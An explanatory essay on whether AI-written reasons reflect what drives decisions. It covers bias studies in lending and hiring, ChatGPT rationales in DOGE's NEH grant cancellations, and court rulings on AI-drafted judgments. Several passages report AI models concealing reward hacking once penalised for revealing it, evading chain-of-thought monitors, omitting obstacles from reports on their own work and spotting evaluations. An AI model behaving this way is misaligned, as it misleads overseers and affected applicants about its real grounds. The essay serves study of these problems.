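*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote in its reasoning, "I don't see any hints in this question," and then used the hint.

A model may also disclose harmful hints more often than helpful ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, so the model has to resolve the conflict in its reasoning, while a helpful hint only makes the answer easier to reach. If so, the reasoning will tend to omit the factors that made a decision easy.

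### One sentence about religion

Exam questions have correct answers, and the hints in these tests are artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, instead varied ordinary details in applications for loans, jobs and university places. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in a model's decisions, whether or not it is unfair. An *unverbalised bias* has to meet two conditions:

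1. When the model decides two versions of each application that differ only in one detail, significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other.
2. The model's reasoning cites that detail as a ground for the decision in at most 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

A model counts as citing a detail from the application if it dismisses the detail as irrelevant, but not if it only repeats it. This rule is lenient, because a model that wrote "religion is not a factor" and still favoured one religion would count as having cited religion.

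Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed details that might matter. Other models wrote the paired versions and checked whether the reasoning cited the detail. The researchers made the usual statistical standard stricter in proportion to the number of details tested, because it would otherwise flag, by chance, about five of every 100 details that had no effect.

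Two versions of a loan application from a fictional Miguel Garcia differed only in an added sentence about his religious affiliation, which was Hindu in one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other, without citing religion in either answer. In the rejection, it described Garcia's debt-to-income ratio (the share of his income that goes to debt payments) as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it described the same ratio as a concern that his creditworthiness outweighed.

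Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. For example, the model might have approved 220 applications only when the applicant belonged to a minority religion and 128 only when the applicant belonged to the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions.

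A model picks its words partly at random, so it can decide the same application differently on two runs. Garcia's two results therefore don't prove that religion decided his case. The imbalance across all the pairs is evidence that religion changed some decisions, but it doesn't show which applicants were affected.

Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalised biases in all, though some came from testing the same thing in different ways, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name. The table gives one example of each main kind.

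| Detail that raised approvals | Model and task | Increase in percentage points | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |

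In one of the ethnicity pairs, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor in Ohio with an income of $156,564 and a weak credit score, wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected him, citing possible fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When it described him as African American, Claude approved him, citing the same figure as "a strong income level". A bank could reasonably question that income, so the rejection looks sound unless someone compares it with the approval.

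Every gender bias that the study detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models not to disadvantage these groups, but have no direct evidence for this. The stated reasons are unfaithful whichever group a bias favours. Applicants of either religion would be given reasons about their debt that didn't mention that their religion had affected how the model treated it.

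Grok's reasoning included demographic details far more often than the other models'. One race-related detail appeared in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. In loan cases, Grok dismissed such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Because dismissals count as citations, Grok had few unverbalised biases and looks like the most transparent model. But if a dismissed detail did shift its decisions, its reasoning contained a false statement, whereas another model's would only have left the detail out.

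### How much the study can support

The effects were small, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6. A three-point effect changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000, so most applicants would have received the same answer either way. But if a lender handles a million applications, about 30,000 decisions would change, and the applicants affected have no way of knowing it.

For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, even though each had passed the strict significance test. One likely reason is that the interval calculation treats the two sets of decisions as separate groups, while the significance test compares them in pairs. The weaker results still need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

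The researchers generated the loan and university applications from public data and gave the models simpler instructions than a real lender probably would. Changing one detail can also change others by accident. A quality check discarded 42 per cent of the candidate details, partly for this reason, but it missed a Hispanic name paired with a Hindu affiliation. An unusual combination could affect a model for reasons unrelated to how it treats religion in general.

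The model that looked for citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. It mostly erred by finding citations that people did not see, so the method probably missed some biases rather than reporting false ones. The researchers also tested the whole method on a copy of Gemma 3 27B that they had instructed to follow a bias. The method found the bias in 34 of 40 cases when they told the copy to keep it out of its reasoning, and correctly classed all 40 cases as verbalised when they told the copy to state it openly.

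Some of these factors may be legitimate. An employer could value Spanish, and a lender might argue that careful writing suggests a careful borrower. The same factor can also be disclosed in one task and hidden in another. Better English raised acceptance in the hiring task by 21.5 percentage points, and 79 per cent of responses cited it in their reasoning. In loan decisions, it had a much smaller effect and was rarely cited.

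### Job applications and instructions against bias

Telling a model not to discriminate may not prevent bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models that screened real résumés, with names changed to suggest a candidate's race or gender. With simple instructions about the job, the models showed almost no bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture from its careers page, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview recommendation rates, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

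Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Writing reasons can therefore change a model's decisions, as it did for the Chinese judges in Liu's study, but an employer can't rely on it to remove racial gaps.

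Karvonen and Marks searched the biased models' justifications for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the candidate's race or gender reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender in any of those cases.

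Removing names from résumés would not solve this, because models also responded to alumni group membership. They favoured candidates with links to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in other ways, so the researchers examined the internal workings of some models that allow it.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared the average lists for texts about Black and White people, and used the difference as a scale for how the model represents race. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint of that scale. If one group averaged 2 and the other 4, every résumé would get 3. The racial gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including the gaps between colleges. This is better evidence that race influenced the decisions than reading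 the justifications could provide, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer renting a commercial model doesn't have.

### A model trained to prefer Canadians

In these studies nobody knew beforehand what the models' decisions depended on. A preliminary experiment, *Do models say what they learn?*, avoided that problem by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow a rule the researchers had chosen. The model assessed fictional applications for a $5,000 loan and had to write its reasoning before its recommendation. Training rewarded it for approving every Canadian, rejecting every American and formatting its answer correctly. The content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

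After about 150 rounds of training, the model had learned the rule. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations matched the applicant's nationality about 99.5 per cent of the time. Nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of the responses, almost the same as before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

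One pair of applications came from a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The reasoning for the Canadian version described this deficit as a minor concern. The reasoning for the American version described it as a sign of financial strain, added that he might soon retire, and concluded that the risk of default was high.

The researchers tested whether the model settled on the recommendation first and then wrote an excuse. In 1,200 cases whose reasoning did not mention nationality, they switched the applicant's nationality, kept the original reasoning, and had the model choose only the recommendation again. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so in most cases nationality shaped the reasoning and the reasoning produced the recommendation.

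So the sentence about the deficit helped cause the American's rejection. But the model would almost certainly have rejected him even without the deficit, because it rejected nearly every American regardless of their finances.

The experiment used one small model, and the researchers call the work incomplete. They suggest that training can only strengthen reasoning a model already writes, so if the model never cites nationality, rewarding correct answers won't make it start. The model's earlier training may also have discouraged it from citing nationality openly. When the researchers trained the model on other rules, based on gender, age, education or occupation, it still rarely cited the attribute as a reason. The main exception was a rule about whether income exceeded expenses, which a loan officer would be expected to discuss.

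### When stated reasoning is more informative

Models can often make a loan decision without any written reasoning, as the yes-or-no answers in the hiring study show. But they may need to write down intermediate steps to complete a long calculation. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only rationalises the answer. They argue that a reader can learn much more from the first kind.

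METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, similarly criticised the hint experiments in a 2025 post. A model can copy a simple hint without working anything out, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. When METR used hints that took several steps to decode, the reasoning usually showed those steps. Researchers at OpenAI found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks typically described the cheating in their reasoning.

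By this argument, the reasoning is most trustworthy on problems unlike Ruth's application. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even on a hard problem, the reasoning a model needs to solve it may not include everything the model uses. A model might have to write out a calculation of Ruth's future payments and still judge the result more harshly because of her postcode.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. No short text could list everything that affected a model's calculation, so an omission may make the reasoning incomplete rather than false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, and none of the loan or hiring results shows that a model tried to mislead anyone. But an explanation fails the rejected applicant if it leaves out a fact that reversed the decision, even if that fact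 is one of thousands of small influences and nobody meant to conceal it.

Developers can also unintentionally turn omission into something closer to concealment. The OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it could keep cheating without writing about it. Similarly, if a lender trained a model to avoid embarrassing words, those words might disappear from its explanations while its decisions stayed the same.

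### Models released in 2026

The loan and hiring studies used models that companies have since replaced. There is less evidence on how the newest models explain such decisions, but OpenAI has published warnings about their reasoning in general. It measures *monitorability*, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

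*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. The company had found no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary text, and in its tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also couldn't yet consistently disguise its reasoning on more complicated problems.

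These results fit the argument that a model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to complete the task. That is a problem for lending, because loan decisions are easy tasks, where a capable model can leave the most out of its written reasoning. But a bank has no reason to tell a model to evade monitoring, so the results don't show how often Astra would omit something in an ordinary credit decision.

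The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new design called a looped Transformer, and that several safety experts feared other companies would develop the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading monitoring in some tests. The commentary also quotes OpenAI as finding that this model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work.

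### Changing one fact and running the case again

An office can test a model's decisions without trusting its reasoning, by rerunning real applications with one fact changed. This works whether or not a model that omits a factor was instructed to hide it, as the test with the deliberately biased copies of Gemma showed.

Such a test can miss small effects if it uses too few applications. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest effect it would detect four times out of five, at the usual statistical standard, if a fifth of all decisions flipped. With 200 pairs of applications, that was a difference of about 9 percentage points, and with 1,600 pairs it was about 3. A bank that tried 200 pairs and found nothing could easily have missed the religion effect. It would need more pairs if it tested many facts at once.

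Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to propose which facts to change. Their method identified formal writing and fluency in Spanish as factors in the decisions, which an auditor working from a standard list of race and gender might not have tested. It can still miss factors the model doesn't propose.

The same method can test the reason in a particular letter. Suppose a bank refuses Ruth a loan, and the letter its model writes gives her debt-to-income ratio as the reason. The bank can run her application 100 times as it stands and 100 times with only the ratio changed to an acceptable one. It needs many runs of each version because the model's answers vary by chance. If rejections fall only from 90 to 85, the ratio made little difference and the letter is misleading. If they fall from 90 to 10, the ratio mattered, and Ruth knows what to work on.

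Asking the model what would have changed its decision does not replace testing the change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who asked models for the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. The changes they produced were often larger than necessary or too small to work. A bank can start from such a suggestion, but it has to make the change and rerun the application before telling Ruth to rely on it.

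Newer models may complicate these tests, because some behave differently when their input looks like an evaluation. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise evaluations than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra. A bank can reduce this risk by sending the altered applications through its normal system, with the same instructions and format as real ones.

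## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT rationales

In the spring of 2025, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, without anyone running tests like these. DOGE was a cost-cutting body President Trump had set up in the Executive Office of the President. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency Congress created in 1965 to support scholarship, museums and archives. In about three weeks, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

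Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and the government had to hand over spreadsheets, emails and testimony. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the cases, described that evidence at length in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### How DOGE chose the grants

NEH normally awarded a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council had reviewed the application, and it almost never cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of cancellations in about twenty years, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

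In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH's staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience awarding grants or assessing humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

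Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from NEH's spreadsheet and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications. Cavanaugh said they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether NEH still had money to pay out.

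Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he told Fox that DOGE should spare any project whose own rationale showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox began sending the cancellation letters that day.

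Press reports disagree about the numbers, and CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* refers to "thousands" of grants. The court papers are more precise, but their figures count different things. Fox's ChatGPT spreadsheet had 1,162 rows of descriptions. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as DEI, which seems to include some that NEH's own staff flagged. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel eventually held about 1,477, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. This fits the plaintiffs' claim that 97 per cent of active grants had been cancelled by 3 April, made in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the memorandum, Fox and Cavanaugh first chose the DEI grants and then added other Biden-era grants that did not match the new administration's priorities.

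### An anthology of Holocaust fiction

One of the grants supported *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to the description in row 316 of the spreadsheet, the work dealt with how to bear witness, remember the victims, and go on living after such destruction.

ChatGPT classified the anthology as DEI. Its rationale was that the project "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights witnessing, memory and resilience. This is a fair summary of the description, but it doesn't explain what makes the book DEI or why that would justify ending its funding. It also doesn't address the quality of the work or whether the grantee had kept to the terms of the grant. DOGE cancelled the grant, and McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed any of ChatGPT's rationales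 before adopting them.

### What the letter told grantees

The grantees did not receive these rationales. One version of the cancellation letter, dated 1 April, did not mention DEI or the subject of any grantee's project. The table compares this letter with the evidence in court.

| What the letter told grantees | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The grant "materially fails to comply" with the grant agreement | DOGE had not examined whether any grantee had broken the terms |
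| The grant no longer served NEH's needs and priorities | Fox and Cavanaugh decided what fitted, and overruled NEH's acting chairman |
| NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda | DOGE wanted to end grants that it linked with DEI or with Biden's administration |
| Exceptional circumstances made the usual notice impossible | Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to stop government employees "dragging their feet" |
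| Michael McDonald had signed it | DOGE staff drafted the letter, typed his name and sent it from an address outside NEH |

The claim about compliance was the worst of these and the plainest example of a performative rationale, because the government accused each recipient of breaking an agreement when nobody had checked. The reference to the president's agenda was closer to the truth but too vague to answer. From it, a grantee could not have known to argue that a book of Soviet Jewish fiction was not DEI, or that the government had no right to cancel a grant for being DEI.

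McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". The use of his name still misleads people. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* states that McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates, although the judge found that DOGE had made the decision.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

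McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no power to make them. Under the First Amendment, the government can choose its own message, but NEH's grants pay for other people's scholarship. Officials therefore can't withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they see in it. She found that DOGE had done this to grants it linked to DEI, and had also penalised grants for their association with the previous administration.

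DOGE violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. It also lacked the authority to cancel them, because Congress had entrusted NEH's grants to the agency's chair, and a presidential order could not transfer that power.

McMahon did not rule on the duty to give reasons. Some plaintiffs had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to test an agency's explanation, but she left those claims undecided. She used the census ruling to explain why the government had to produce its full file. Cancelling the anthology's grant would have been just as unlawful if the letter had told the grantee the whole truth.

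The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

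Officials had adopted ChatGPT's classifications as their own, and that was enough for her answer, whether or not ChatGPT had motives. By the same reasoning, a public office that pasted a model's reasons into Ruth's refusal letter could not later disown them, at least if they were discriminatory.

### The government's case and a possible appeal

The government had better arguments than the one about ChatGPT. It argued that DOGE was carrying out lawful presidential orders, that an elected administration may change priorities and cut spending, and that the government need not subsidise everyone's speech. McMahon accepted much of this for future grants, but she objected to DOGE cancelling existing ones because of their viewpoint, particularly when Congress had told NEH to support work on minority cultures. The government also insisted that McDonald had made the final decisions. He testified that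 he had, but he could not explain why some grants were kept and others cancelled.

The government's strongest argument may be that a dispute over grant money is really a contract claim, which belongs in the specialised Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had partly or wholly blocked lower-court orders that stopped agencies from ending grants. The Authors Guild conceded that those emergency orders appeared to rule out its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. McMahon held that constitutional claims were different because they did not depend on the grant agreements. An appeal court could disagree with her on jurisdiction without approving of what DOGE did.

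The ruling permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government also had to withdraw its cancellation letters, but did not have to pay the grantees immediately. Some grantees may need to bring a separate case to get their money. On the day of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

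### Sorting some grants and labelling others

ChatGPT's "Yes" had a different role from the explanation that followed it, and could change what happened to a grant. NEH's staff had seen no connection with DEI in the grants they marked "not applicable", so ChatGPT's answer may have been what put those grants on the DEI list. Cavanaugh also testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. But if the staff had already rated a grant "high", or Fox had already listed it among the "Craziest Grants", the "Yes" probably just labelled a decision that Fox had more or less made.

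Fox's prompt made ChatGPT answer before explaining, so the explanation came too late to affect the answer, unless the version he used reasoned before replying. The explanation could still have served as a check if someone had read it and asked whether it made sense.

Many of the explanations would have failed that check. ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's new pavilion with DEI because the exhibit would be "inclusive", and a medical humanities programme at Georgetown University because it would improve students' well-being. When lawyers showed McDonald the rationale for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers DOGE wanted and produced them. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project could relate "at all" to diversity or inclusion.

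McDonald's email of 1 April came closest to being a check. He pointed out that some rationales did not support cancelling the grants. DOGE cancelled those grants anyway, so those rationales were only for show.

A "No" from ChatGPT may not have helped a grantee much either. Of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, 1,057 were labelled DEI. DOGE therefore cancelled about 420 grants without that label and kept about 40, so it cancelled roughly nine in ten of the unlabelled grants. This estimate is rough because the counts come from different documents. But it suggests that the anthology would probably have lost its grant whatever ChatGPT had answered, because NEH had awarded it under Biden. Ruth's application was in a similar position when she was over the income limit and also lacked proof that she owned her house. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants solely because of their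 supposed link with DEI. She may be right about why the staff acted, even if they would have found another ground had that one failed.

Some rationales do seem to have matched Fox's thinking. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the American Civil War. ChatGPT called the film DEI because it explored an event that had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, because the film was "focused on a singular race". The stated reason was therefore probably Fox's real reason, though it was unconstitutional.

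### The rationales as evidence

The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. After McMahon ordered it to complete the file, it produced about 3,700 more, including the material on ChatGPT. The plaintiffs could then point to hundreds of rationales that mentioned little except a project's connection to a race, sex or religion, and question Fox and McDonald about them under oath. The plaintiffs also complained that officials had failed to preserve messages on Signal, a private messaging app. The judge refused to impose penalties, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that losing the messages harmed their case.

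One pair of grants resembled the experiments on loan applications. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon concluded that race explained the difference. That may be right, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. A better test would change only the words "Chinese American" and run each version many times.

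She also read the rationales as evidence of why ChatGPT had answered "Yes". The studies of loans and hiring give good reason to doubt that a model's explanation shows why it gave its answer. This doubt matters less for her ruling because Fox had adopted the rationales and defended some of them in his testimony, which made them evidence of what the officials were willing to act on.

Fox could have asked ChatGPT for only a "Yes" or "No", which would have sorted the grants just as well and given the plaintiffs much less to quote. Two people could hardly have written a thousand explanations in three weeks, so using ChatGPT created a fuller record than officials in such a hurry would normally leave. Another office might learn from this to leave out the explanations or ask for ones that sound more neutral. The rationales came to light only because the plaintiffs could afford a year of litigation.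 A grantee who had only the letter would not have known they existed.

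## Judgments and awards whose reasons a machine drafted

Judges and arbitrators (private judges whom the parties to a contract choose to settle disputes) use chatbots too. In 2026, courts in four countries heard challenges to decisions whose reasons a machine had, or might have, written. They overturned two decisions and upheld the other two.

### Five authorities that did not exist

The Osman health centre in Montreal, which provides adult care for the regional health authority, claimed about $1.2 million for a period of almost three years when it had beds available but no residents. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract allowed 90 days for a formal notice of disagreement, but nobody sent one until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the parties for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late.

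The arbitrator's award cited one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier award. None of them existed, and the court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

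Quebec's courts can't overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan also rejected the claimants' argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, since the Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar notice period against a building contractor. Jeanniot could have justified much the same conclusion by citing that real decision, but he didn't.

Sheehan relied on procedure instead. The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten names and were entitled to have him decide. Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, and quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

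Sheehan had no direct evidence of how Jeanniot had used AI. He inferred from the fictitious authorities that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". The citations show that Jeanniot didn't check his sources, but they don't quite prove that he delegated the decision, since he could easily have decided for himself that a notice more than two years late was too late. Sheehan's stronger argument is that the invented authorities were the award's only legal support, so a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked them up.

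Under the ruling, an award might still survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point. Sheehan added that an appeal court might uphold a decision despite the same fault, because it can judge for itself whether the decision is correct.

### An order that nobody had reviewed

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and misquoted the law, according to the appeal ruling quoted in PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge Kicked Off* (2026), a partisan column. After the state's lawyers complained, Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view. The headline of ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion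 with made-up allegations, parties* quotes his response to the questions that followed.

In October, after a senator had asked about AI, Wingate (2025) wrote to the director of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". He said his staff had then filed an early draft that had not gone through the usual checks. He had called the mistakes "clerical" because, in his view, they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

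By then Wingate had issued a longer-lasting injunction, which incorporated the corrected order by reference. The corrected order still cited a decision that doesn't exist. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

The use of AI seems to have mattered more in the panel's decision to reassign the case than in its ruling against the injunction, which had serious legal faults of its own. To block a whole law on free-speech grounds, a court has to work out what the law covers and whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Wingate had dismissed this test as a "supposed" formality, according to Stieber's *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (2026). The panel reassigned the case because "an objective observer might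 question the impartiality of the proceedings", as quoted in Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Before the hearing, it had told the lawyers to be ready to discuss reassignment "especially in light of the use of AI", as MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reported.

*5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one appeal judge at that hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. This is a question about the operative basis, and Wingate had no good answer, because either the invented facts had influenced him or much of his first order was only for show. The panel complained that he never explained why he had included irrelevant material, or what justified the order without it.

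### Two decisions that survived

Themba Khaba, an acting judge in Johannesburg, ruled that two children should stay at their private school while their father sought permission to appeal an earlier ruling. The father's lawyers found 11 false or inaccurate citations in Khaba's judgment, including a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA* that does not exist. A senior librarian confirmed the errors, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. In *FJL v TGO* (July 2026), three appeal judges nevertheless agreed that the children should stay.

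One of them, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately about the citations. A column on ITWeb quotes her: "A judgment must reflect the Judge's considered view". She said that Khaba's judgment would have violated the constitutional right to a fair hearing if "the true decision-maker was a machine". But she made no finding that he had used AI. She had not asked him, because she thought judges shouldn't settle such a matter privately. She referred it to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate lawyers who serve as acting judges.

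The father had argued that the court should hear the matter afresh, because Khaba could not have considered cases that don't exist. But the appeal judges could decide the school question themselves, so the order no longer depended on Khaba's reasons. Sheehan had left this possibility open in Quebec. The Supreme Court of India took a stricter view the same month, holding that reliance on hallucinated material (text an AI system made up) warrants setting a judgment aside, according to ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*.

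The false citations are harmful even if the order is correct. Nzimande (2026), in *Judges under AI scrutiny*, points out that other courts and lawyers read and cite a judgment after the case ends. They are entitled to assume that the judge did the reasoning.

In the Italian case, a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, ruled against a local company and left part of a chatbot's reply in the ruling. The chatbot had offered to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, following the approach already selected. The company appealed, and the Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the ruling, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*. The appeal court held that traces of a chatbot don't prove that the judge had delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the final decision. The company has taken the case to Italy's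 Supreme Court.

The fragment suggests that the judge wanted help with wording, but only the whole conversation would show who proposed the approach. A judge who asks a chatbot for three ways to decide a case and picks one has also selected an approach.

| Case | Who decided | Who wrote the reasons | What went wrong | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | The arbitrator in name, though the court found that he had delegated his authority | Probably an AI tool, at least in part | All five supporting authorities were fictitious | An arbitrator must decide and write the reasons himself |
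| Mississippi | The judge | A clerk using Perplexity drafted the first order | Invented parties, quotations and declarations, then a poorly reasoned injunction | Legal errors, and doubt about the judge's impartiality |
| Johannesburg | The acting judge, then three appeal judges | Unproven | 11 false or inaccurate citations | The order was right, and nobody had proved that a machine decided |
| Cagliari | The judge in Oristano | The judge, with a chatbot's help | Part of the chatbot's reply stayed in the ruling | The judge had made the decision |

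### Deciding first and asking for reasons afterwards

These rulings all allow some help. Sheehan would allow an arbitrator to use research assistants, clerks, translators and lawyers' notes, as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the text. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines let judges delegate proofreading and dictation but never a decision, according to Mondaq. Opperman accepts AI as an assistant but not as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance", as quoted in ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*.

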